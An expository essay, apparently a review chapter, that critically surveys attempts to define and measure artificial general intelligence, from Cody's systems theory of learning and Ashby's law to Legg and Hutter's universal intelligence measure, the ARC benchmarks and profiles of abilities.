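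They acknowledge that some attempts to define AGI better are thoughtful, but reject the idea that better definitions would solve the problem. Their main reasons are that people want AGI to be a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But that goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it just as much.

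Their case against making AGI the goal of the whole field is much stronger than their case against anyone working on it. A field with many goals would have room for a few people trying to build a complete thinking system, and they could be quite specific about what they mean, as Wang has been. The field might even need them. If Brachman was right that intelligence depends on how the parts work together, researchers who each pursue a separate, well-specified goal could all succeed and still not know how to build a thinking machine.

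## A general systems theory of learning: Cody's proposal of 2021

At the AGI movement's 2021 conference, Cody offered a mathematical language for describing a thinking machine, while most members of the movement wanted to build one. He wanted engineers to be able to describe a learning system without first specifying which problems it solves or what method it uses.

Cody came to the subject as a systems engineer. His research covers machine learning for hydraulic actuators, industrial compressors and rotorcraft, according to *Tyler Cody*, his staff profile at the Virginia Tech National Security Institute. An engineer who adds a learning program to a compressor has to know how it will affect the rest of the machine, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

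Cody's proposal extended his doctoral work on transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned from one problem to help with another. In *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning*, Cody and Beling (2021) had criticised existing accounts for emphasising domain and task and neglecting the structure and behaviour of the systems involved.

### Systems as relations

General systems theory studies properties that systems can share whatever they are made of. Mihajlo Mesarovic developed a mathematical version with Yasuhiko Takahara. Engineers often draw a system as boxes joined by arrows, and Mesarovic and Takahara wanted to give such diagrams an exact meaning without limiting what the diagrams could describe. The result would be more precise than a description in words but less detailed than a full mathematical model.

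They defined a system as a relation on sets:

S ⊂ V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

Each set V contains the states that one part can be in. The product of the sets contains every combination of those states, and the system S consists of the combinations that can occur. For example, a room can be cold or warm and a boiler can be on or off, which makes four combinations. A working thermostat allows only cold with the boiler on and warm with the boiler off. The relation leaves out what the parts are made of, so it could also describe an animal that shivers only when it is cold.

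A theorist can then add detail. In an input-output system, some sets represent influences from the surroundings and others represent the system's effects on its surroundings. A goal-seeking system also has internal feedback. One relation assigns a value to what the system does, and another uses these values to adjust a setting inside it.

### Cody's learning system

Cody combined the two types. In his definition, a goal-seeking system learns a rule from data, and an input-output system applies the rule. The whole is a relation among eight sets:

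- X, the inputs, and Y, the outputs;
- D, the data, which are pairs of inputs and outputs;
- Θ, the parameters, or settings the system can choose from;
- H, the hypotheses, which give a rule from inputs to outputs for each setting;
- A, the algorithm, which takes the data and chooses a setting;
- G, the goal relation, which gives each setting a value in light of the data;
- E, the seeking relation, which uses the data and these values to select a setting.

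In symbols, A: D → Θ, H: Θ × X → Y, G: D × Θ → V and E: V × D → Θ, where V is the set of possible values.

A simple spam filter fits this definition. It receives emails with one to four exclamation marks in the subject line and labels an email as spam if the number of marks reaches a threshold. The threshold can be from 1 to 5, and at 5 the filter labels nothing as spam. The filter chooses its threshold using three emails that a person has labelled. The emails with one and two marks are labelled as not spam, and the one with four marks is labelled as spam.

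Cody describes learning systems at three levels. At the elementary level, a researcher sees only that data and new emails go in and labels come out. Given these three examples, the filter labels emails with three or four marks as spam. If someone relabels the two-mark example as spam, the filter also labels new emails with two marks as spam. The researcher can therefore tell that the data control the labels, but not how. A lookup table with an answer for every combination of data and email would look the same, as in Block's thought experiment.

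The cascade level separates the part that chooses a threshold from the part that uses it, so the researcher can work out everything the filter could learn. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four inputs as spam or not spam, but the five thresholds produce only five of them. No data could teach this filter that emails with two or three marks are spam and the others are not. Learning theorists call the variety of labellings a program can produce its capacity, and use it to estimate how many examples the program needs.

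At the goal-seeking level, the researcher also sees how the filter chooses.

| Threshold | Number of marks labelled as spam | Errors on the three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 1 |

The goal relation supplies the errors in the last column. The seeking relation picks the threshold with the fewest errors, but 3 and 4 are tied. A filter that breaks the tie by choosing the lower threshold treats a new email with three marks as spam, and one that chooses the higher threshold delivers it. Both filters have the same task and data, and both score perfectly on the examples, so a researcher has to look at the seeking relation to find out why their results differ.

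The goal relation needs a threshold before it can give a value, while the seeking relation needs a value before it can give a threshold. Cody holds that nobody can break this part of a learning system down into input-output systems. Engineers who build a learner therefore cannot always rely on the saying "If the parts work, the whole will work". The spam filter illustrates this difficulty poorly because a programmer can score all five thresholds first and then pick the best. In a network with millions of settings, nobody can try every combination, so a training program adjusts the settings a little, checks the error and repeats. Each step is still an ordinary calculation that a programmer can test.

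### Cody's argument

Cody's case for this theory has three steps:

1. Theories of learning treat domain and task as basic.
2. An AGI in use may not divide into pairs of domains and tasks.
3. We therefore need a theory that can describe learning without relying on such pairs or on a particular method of solving them.

He gives three reasons for the second step. An AGI may need so much variety that nobody can connect its design with its results. It may emerge from many interacting systems. It may also merge with its surroundings until nobody can say where it ends.

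The first step is true of much machine learning, though the vocabulary suits some programs better than others. A spam filter has a fairly clear domain, but AlphaZero learned from positions in its own games, so its inputs changed as its play improved. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, whom Cody cites on this point, complained in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) that AI researchers used tasks everywhere but had no general theory of them. Researchers may therefore have treated tasks as basic mainly because they had never analysed them.

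### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Cody's first reason for the second step draws on a law that Ross Ashby, who had shown his homeostat at Dartmouth, named. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), he asked how well a regulator can keep something steady against disturbances. He measured variety as the number of different possibilities, or in bits, where each extra bit doubles that number.

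Suppose a draught can lower a room's temperature by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7. That is eight possible disturbances, or 3 bits. The heater can add either 0 or 4 degrees, which is two settings, or 1 bit. It works best if it switches on whenever the draught takes away 4 degrees or more. The room then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold, which is four outcomes, or 2 bits.

No other way of using two settings would leave fewer outcomes. If the heater never changes its setting, eight draughts lead to eight different temperatures. Two draughts can lead to the same temperature only if the heater responds to them differently, so with two settings, each final temperature can cover at most two draughts. Eight draughts therefore leave at least four temperatures. In bits, the law of requisite variety is

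V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

or 2 = 3 − 1 in this case. If the difference is negative, the minimum is zero.

| Heat the heater can add, in degrees | Variety of responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 1 bit | 4 (2 bits) |
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 2 bits | 2 (1 bit) |
| Any whole number from 0 to 7 | 3 bits | 1 (0 bits) |

The law gives only a minimum. Eight settings are no help if the heater cannot detect the draught or chooses its settings at random.

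The calculation also assumes that different draughts lead to different temperatures when the heater's setting is fixed, but insulation can make this untrue. If thick walls halve the effect of the draughts, so that each pair of neighbouring draughts has the same effect, a heater that adds either nothing or 2 degrees can hold the room to two temperatures. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting another term for the variety that the surroundings absorb, which is 1 bit in this example.

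People often leave this term out and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this simpler rule is not true in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complex environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which argues for bringing cybernetics back to design AI agents, still uses the simpler rule as its first theorem.

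Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. This makes it certain, but applying it requires first listing the disturbances, responses and outcomes. Such a list is easy to make for a heater, but nobody has one for a general intelligence.

Cody combines the law with chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences can grow until nobody can predict the result. He concludes that a method capable of AGI would need almost unlimited variety, and that nobody could reliably predict its results from its design or work out its design from its results. The law gives some support to the claim about variety, since a hotel employee who has to deal with any emergency needs many possible responses. But variety doesn't make something unpredictable. A pocket calculator can give billions of different answers, and anyone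 who knows arithmetic can predict them all.

The second half of Cody's conclusion is still plausible, because today's neural networks already behave this way to some extent. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, observe that engineers specify the functions inside neural networks in nearly the same way for a huge range of uses, even when they want very different results. For example, you cannot tell from AlphaZero's method whether it will play chess or Go.

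But an unpredictable machine can still have a task. Kasparov couldn't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, yet both were plainly playing chess. So Cody's first reason is a good argument for testing machines as well as studying their designs, but a weak one against describing their work in terms of domains and tasks.

### General intelligence from many agents

The second reason was that AGI might emerge from many interacting systems. More researchers have taken up this idea since companies began connecting AI agents to one another. AI agents are programs that take a series of actions to reach a goal, such as searching the web or running code.

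*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has general intelligence although each agent has only some of the necessary skills. Similarly, a hotel can cook dinner, keep accounts and repair a boiler even if no employee can do all three, because the receptionist knows whom to call. The network would depend on standard ways for agents to communicate. General intelligence would take longer to emerge if companies found it expensive to replace human work with agents.

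*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a later stage, in which many AGIs together become more intelligent than any one of them. They might form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, whose beliefs and goals could differ from those of its members. People might design such a group, or it might develop unplanned from a market in AI services.

If either scenario comes true, a list of what each agent can do will not be enough to describe the whole. Two hotels with equally skilled staff may deal with a burst pipe very differently if the receptionist in one doesn't have the plumber's number. A researcher could look for this effect in AI by connecting the same agents in different ways and comparing the range of problems each network can solve.

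Researchers can still set tasks for a network like this as a whole. In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that systems of agents can learn from far fewer examples than a single large model and handle new examples better. They begin with a router that sends each task to a suitable specialist, then consider more complicated networks in which agents pass work to one another. They argue for many agents because real-world tasks vary widely, which keeps their argument within the problem-solving framing.

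*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) challenges the idea that general intelligence has to emerge from anything. It argues that human intelligence is mostly expertise in particular fields, which is brittle and transfers poorly to other fields. A large enough "archipelago of experts" would then deserve to count as a general intelligence. If so, AGI might divide quite neatly into domains and tasks.

This is close to the "big switch" that some researchers proposed in DENDRAL's time, and neither includes the ability to learn a new field.

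### Where the system ends

Cody's third reason is the most convincing because it already applies to ordinary programs. When a spam filter blocks certain words, spammers stop using them. The filter's labels therefore affect which emails it receives later, so its domain depends partly on its own behaviour.

Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie had drawn on systems engineering before Cody, in *Toward the Starting Line* (2017). They suggested that researchers treat an AGI as part of the environment it inhabits, using the theory that engineers apply to controllers such as autopilots. They compared such a machine to a self-regulating organism, though they described their paper as speculative.

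Cody's group developed the idea in the 2022 paper on core and periphery. Engineers usually divide a machine into components, specify what each must do, build them separately and put them together. This method works if each component behaves the same way after assembly as before. Cody and colleagues argue that the method may fail for AI, because a component that changes its surroundings also changes its own future inputs. They therefore consider what engineering would be like if intelligence belonged to the relation between a system and its environment, rather than to the system alone.

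In place of components, they divide a system into a core, which stays the same between two times, and a periphery, which does not. They write the change between time t and a later time t′ as

R = {X(t′) \ X(t), Y(t′) \ Y(t)}

where X(t′) \ X(t) means the inputs present at the later time but not at the earlier one. R is the periphery and the rest of the system is the core. If a hotel takes bookings by phone and email in January and by phone, email and app in June, phone and email are in the core and the app is in the periphery. The formula has a gap, however. If the hotel also stops taking bookings by fax, fax never enters the periphery, although Cody and colleagues say in words that the periphery is whatever is not the same at both times.

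Cody and colleagues place a neural network's general machinery, such as the way layers pass on information, in the core. The trained settings belong to the periphery, as do the training data if an engineer counts them as part of the system. This division is sensible because engineers can test the machinery once and reuse it, but have to check the settings for each new use. Cody and colleagues also suggest tracking elements that move from the periphery into the core, which would show what a system has absorbed from its environment.

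Finding the core and periphery, however, requires deciding which inputs and outputs belong to the system. Cody and colleagues admit that this needs a boundary, at least for the moment, although they introduced the idea to deal with boundaries that dissolve. They left the question of how boundaries change to later research. In *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) worked on a related problem, how to define closure exactly. In this group's work, closure means roughly that a system's outputs return to it as inputs.

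### Later tests

In *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) look for cores and peripheries in real systems, starting with living things and minds. DNA changes slowly and belongs to the core, while connections between nerve cells change quickly and belong to the periphery. A detective's settled beliefs are core and open questions are periphery. These examples show how widely the terms apply, but almost anything has some parts that change more slowly than others.

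Shadab and colleagues then ran a small experiment with ResNet-50, a neural network for recognising images. They trained it on pictures in 10 categories, with 40 passes through the data, and then retrained it in the same way on a similar collection with 100 categories to represent a change in the environment. They measured the variety of the network's settings in several layers. At least three layers changed very little during the retraining, and the middle layers changed most. They concluded that even a simple engineered system has a core and a periphery.

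This is weak evidence, because the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise. If layers change by different amounts, some must change least. The result would have been more informative if Shadab and colleagues had predicted which layers would stay the same, or shown that freezing those layers did no harm while freezing the others did. They present the experiment only as an illustration and say that their theory best fits systems that interact closely with their surroundings, which a network that sorts a fixed set of pictures does not do.

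Fraud detection is a better test case, since fraudsters respond to whatever the detector catches. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (du Preez, Beling and Cody, 2024) applies the theory to programs that keep learning as new data arrive, using health insurance fraud as its example. It distinguishes a change in a system's structure from a change in its behaviour. If the insurer adds a question to its claim form, or wants the program to identify the type of fraud as well as detect it, the structure changes. If the form stays the same but dishonest doctors start billing for different treatments, only the behaviour changes.

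The distinction is useful because the two changes call for different repairs. An engineer may have to redesign the program to handle a new question, while more training on recent claims may be enough for new billing habits. But du Preez and colleagues build the distinction from the same components as domain and task. They define structure as {X, Y} and behaviour as P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of input and output, which is the product of the domain's P(X) and the task's P(Y|X).

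### Keeping the task and making it exact

Cody and Thórisson and colleagues all thought that AI's idea of a task was too weak for general intelligence, but they responded in almost opposite ways. Thórisson and colleagues wanted to make the idea rigorous. They compared AI with aircraft design, where an engineer can vary the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and understand how each change makes the flight harder. AI researchers had no comparable way to say how playing a board game differs from answering questions.

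They wanted a theory that would let researchers do six things:

- compare tasks;
- describe them in more or less abstract terms;
- estimate how much time and energy they take;
- measure their complexity;
- break them into smaller tasks;
- build new ones.

Such a theory would let researchers compare the results of systems that took different tests. That would have helped the AGI movement, whose members could not agree on a shared test.

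Thórisson and colleagues define a world by its variables, the range of values each can have, the laws by which they change, the relations that always hold between them, and a starting state. An environment is the part of the world that matters for some purpose. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. A task is a problem assigned to an agent in a particular way. A driver with a map and a driver who only hears "warmer" or "colder" have different tasks even if their start and destination are the same.

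In their example, a car with a mass of 2 units starts from rest at position 2 on a frictionless surface. It must get past position 10 in less than 5 seconds with some of its 10 units of energy left. The agent sees only the car's position and controls only its power. At full power, the car arrives in about 2.9 seconds but has used up all its energy after 1 second. At a power of 0.15, it keeps 8.5 units but takes almost 10 seconds.

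Thórisson and colleagues offer both as solutions, but neither meets their goal, because the first leaves no energy and the second takes too long. A steady power of 1.5 would work, getting the car there in about 4.6 seconds with about 3 units of energy left. The mistake illustrates an advantage of their approach, since anyone can find it with a little physics, while nobody could check a vaguely worded task this way.

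They include the agent's body in the theory but leave out its mind. They wanted to avoid confusing the learner with its task, because a researcher who changes both at once cannot tell which caused a change in the score. This conflicts with the 2022 paper, in which Cody's group held that researchers may be unable to separate an intelligent system from its environment. In practice, a company can use both approaches. It can compare two spam filters on the same stored emails, then watch the better one for a few months to see how spammers react.

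Thórisson and colleagues also wrote that the field would need theories of learning, agents and teaching as well as a theory of tasks. A theory like Cody's could fill one of these gaps, but it would have to explain much more about the learner than it does now.

### How much the definition explains

Cody wanted to turn attention from problems to the "thinking participants themselves". Yet his definition includes input-output pairs and a goal that usually measures error, so a critic could call it problem solving in a different notation. Cody answers that he used input-output pairs because machine learning normally does, and that the theory does not require them. The values in the goal relation don't have to be errors either. A machine could, for instance, value new experiences, as Minsky suggested in 1961.

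The two spam filters offer a better reply. They share a domain, task, data and score, but the seeking relation shows how they differ. Cody's theory therefore describes something about the learner that a benchmark can miss. It loses this advantage at the elementary level, where it treats the learner as a closed box. Returning to cybernetics doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* explains that Ashby and Wiener thought the inside of a complex system was often inaccessible or irrelevant, and that people could learn enough to control it by probing its inputs and outputs.

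The definition is less useful for explaining thinking. It covers both AlphaZero and a filter with five settings, and gives no basis for calling one more intelligent than the other. It also excludes the Logic Theorist, which Simon had called a thinking machine, because it did not learn from data. A theorist could add memory, planning or language, since Mesarovic's method is to begin with very little and add structure, but the explanation of thinking would then come mostly from those additions.

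Newell and Wang also wanted to study whole systems, but they specified mechanisms. Soar has production rules and NARS has a way of weighing evidence, so each makes specific claims that could be wrong. Cody does not specify mechanisms because nobody knows which ones an AGI will use. This is reasonable, but it means the theory makes few predictions. The 2021 paper usefully organizes other people's results by sorting 11 existing concerns of learning theory into three levels. For example, it places capacity at the cascade level and error at the goal-seeking level.

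A defender of Cody's theory could say that block diagrams make no predictions either, and engineers could hardly work without them. This is probably the best case for the theory, since Cody offered it partly as a common language for engineers and the people who will use their machines. If so, it should be judged by whether engineers who use it design better systems or find faults sooner.

Systems research has faced this problem before. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cybernetics and Systems Research*, Gershenson, Csermely and colleagues (2013) describe how the field's ideas spread so widely that people now use them without knowing their origin. They think complexity science, which took over many of the field's aims, spread partly because its researchers tested theories against observations and dropped those that failed. They warn systems researchers against "focussing on systems and forgetting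 about the data".

Cody and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had yet to demonstrate the practical value of core and periphery. They called for theorems, a point-by-point comparison with existing engineering methods, and a trial on a system with general intelligence.

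## Measuring general intelligence with a single score

Critics of the problem-solving framing often object that it rewards narrow machines, because a program can top a benchmark and be useless at everything else. A defender can reply by measuring performance on every problem instead of one. Shane Legg, who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter formalized this reply in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and wrote a formula that gives any agent a single score.

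### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that receives information and chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They included a goal because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that wasn't trying to do anything. They used rewards because these work without language, as when someone trains a dog with treats.

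In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads will come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32 per cent. An intelligent player would notice this after a while and start guessing two.

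An agent therefore has to learn in order to do well, which raises the question of how long it may take. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that earns an average of 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, and 1 in every round after that. The explorer is far behind after 100 rounds but catches up in round 640. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit for every environment, so they required only that the total reward in each one never exceed 1. An environment that gives most of its reward early then favors quick learners, and one that gives it later leaves time to explore.

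### The formula

Legg and Hutter's measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The terms are:

- Σ, which adds up the results for every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, including those with an element of chance;
- V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ), the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
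- 2^(−K(μ)), the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Complexity also differs from difficulty, since an environment could be extremely complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

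The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and a finite score can't be divided equally among them. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

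The following toy example has three environments. The specialist scores perfectly in the simplest and zero in the others, while the all-rounder scores fairly well in two and moderately in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Adds to score | All-rounder's reward | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| More complex | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
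| Most complex | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

Both agents score 0.5, although most people would call the all-rounder more generally intelligent. The sum doesn't show the difference because the specialist is good at the environment with the most weight. Legg and Hutter observe that Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is a complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Even a simple program that kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would score higher. So the formula penalises narrowness, but only by the weight of the environments an agent can't handle.

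A score close to the maximum is more informative. In the toy case, a perfect agent would score 0.875, and any agent scoring above 0.75 must have earned something in all three environments.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a version that a computer can estimate. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the formula.

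The definition places no limits on an agent's internal workings. A large enough lookup table could score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because a finite number of simple environments carries almost all the weight. Nobody could build such a table, for the same kind of reason that nobody could build Block's conversation machine, but it would still count as highly intelligent. This makes the definition the most general form of the problem-solving framing.

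### Skill that data can buy

Legg and Hutter distinguished skill from intelligence. They wrote that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. François Chollet, one of the researchers Koch and Peterson interviewed, based his own measure on this distinction.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of the new situations a system can handle by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result over many tasks. Suppose two programs start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill. If one needs 10 units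 of experience and the other needs 990, the totals are 20 and 1,000, so the first program is 50 times as efficient. Wang was similarly interested in how fast a system improves, but Chollet also counts what the system knew at the start.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defined his quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical test of the same idea.

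### Three versions of ARC

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how researchers tried to solve the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of handwritten operations. Teams later began to adjust neural networks on the examples in each puzzle they were trying to solve, and the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5 per cent. Language models also improved sharply once they could reason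 at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams also passed 85 per cent.

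ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A first-time player might press a key, notice that a block moves, and gradually work out that the block has to reach a particular corner.

Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

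level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. A machine that beats the person can earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A machine that matches people on the first four levels but fails the last scores 10/15, or about 67 per cent.

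The Foundation reports that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is less demanding than it sounds, since many people failed some games. But the human figure for each level comes only from people who completed it, which makes the comparison harder for a machine because it has to compete with the more successful players.

When the games came out, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum score, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives recent results and the money or computing power they required.

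| Version | System | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | Vakde's small network | 44% | 67 cents in total |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 contest | Winning entry | 24% | 20 cents a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 public leaderboard | Frieder's entry | 87.22% | Four graphics chips for 12 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 public leaderboard | Frieder's entry | 75.56% | One graphics chip for nine hours |
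| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The last two results cost about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, which the Foundation keeps from the public but uses to test companies' models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an openly available language model, compressed to fit on modest hardware. During the games, the model wrote confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it could consult later. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

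Newer models have scored higher in the standard setup. Faisal reports 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100 per cent when its reasoning was preserved. The Foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

### Has ARC escaped Chollet's objection?

High scores on the first two versions of ARC may partly reflect skill gained from large amounts of training data. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning correctly matched numbers in the grid to ARC's colours without being told which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence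 that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by keeping most of its games secret and making them different from the public ones. Its score still covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure, because it counts the actions a machine takes in a game but not its training data or the time it spends thinking between moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, which is impressive evidence that it can learn a new game quickly. But a person who had read as much as a language model and had unlimited time to think might also need fewer actions.

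Some researchers limit the training data instead. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the ARC puzzles and withholding the test answers. The network scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69 per cent on the same test. Both scores are low by current standards, but Chollet's measure divides by experience, so such networks might rank above some systems that solve far more puzzles.

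### Profiles of mental abilities

The toy case showed how a total can hide what an agent is good at, and an obvious remedy is to publish the separate scores. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared machines with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and the storage of long-term memories. They took the list from a psychological theory of how human abilities are related. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored a little under 60, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

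The profile of scores on each ability is more useful than the total because it shows engineers what to work on. A machine that scored full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would get 90 out of 100, but if it worked in a hotel, it would have to relearn where the rooms were every morning. An engineer who saw only the 90 might think the machine was nearly finished.

A profile also comes closer to describing a system, since its headings resemble a list of the parts of a mind. Wang would probably put it between his capability and function goals. But researchers still measure each ability by setting problems, and the profile leaves out how the abilities work together, which was Brachman's concern in 2006. Two machines could have identical profiles even if one used its memory whenever it reasoned and the other never did.

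Using human psychology to choose the abilities creates another difficulty. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that a vocabulary test is evidence of a child's intelligence because vocabulary and other abilities tend to go together in people. A programmer can give a machine any vocabulary, so the same score is much weaker evidence of the machine's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many abilities separately instead of inferring one from another. Their list may still omit an ability that nobody thought to test because every adult has it.

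Roitblat's broader objection is that success does not show how it was achieved. His example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a draughtboard when two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Someone with more insight would notice that each domino covers one black square and one red one. The missing corners are both red, which leaves 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

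Both methods give the right answer here, but a tester could tell them apart by asking about a much larger board. The colour argument works at once on a board of any size, while the number of arrangements soon becomes too large to search. Roitblat is right that a single success is weak evidence about the method used, but a tester who chooses the next problem carefully can rule some methods out, much as the examiner in Turing's viva voce does. A fixed benchmark doesn't let the tester choose the next problem.

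### Bennett's objection

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that Legg and Hutter, like Chollet, measure the wrong thing because they treat intelligence as a property of software. Software can act only through a body or some other interpreter. Bennett writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same.

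Suppose a hotel installs the same program in two robots, but only one has an arm long enough to reach the valve that stops a burst pipe. Only that robot prevents a flood, and nobody could have predicted this by studying the program alone. Bennett calls the idea of a separate software mind "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body.

A version of the problem affects Legg and Hutter's formula, because the complexity of an environment depends on the programming language used to describe it. In the toy case, another language might make the third environment the simplest and the first the most complex. The specialist's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the all-rounder's would rise to 0.65. Bennett reports that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent optimal.

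Legg and Hutter had a partial answer. Switching to another language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, because a short program can translate between the two. They thought this number would be small for reasonable languages. A few extra bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but the simplest environments carry most of the weight, and their descriptions are short. If the translation takes only 10 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 1,024. Bennett's objection is therefore serious for this formula, and Chollet's measure has a similar weakness.

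A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend on its harness, the software that shows it a game and passes on its moves. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described changing the harness but not the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game became too long. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), when the new harness kept the reasoning and condensed long records, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

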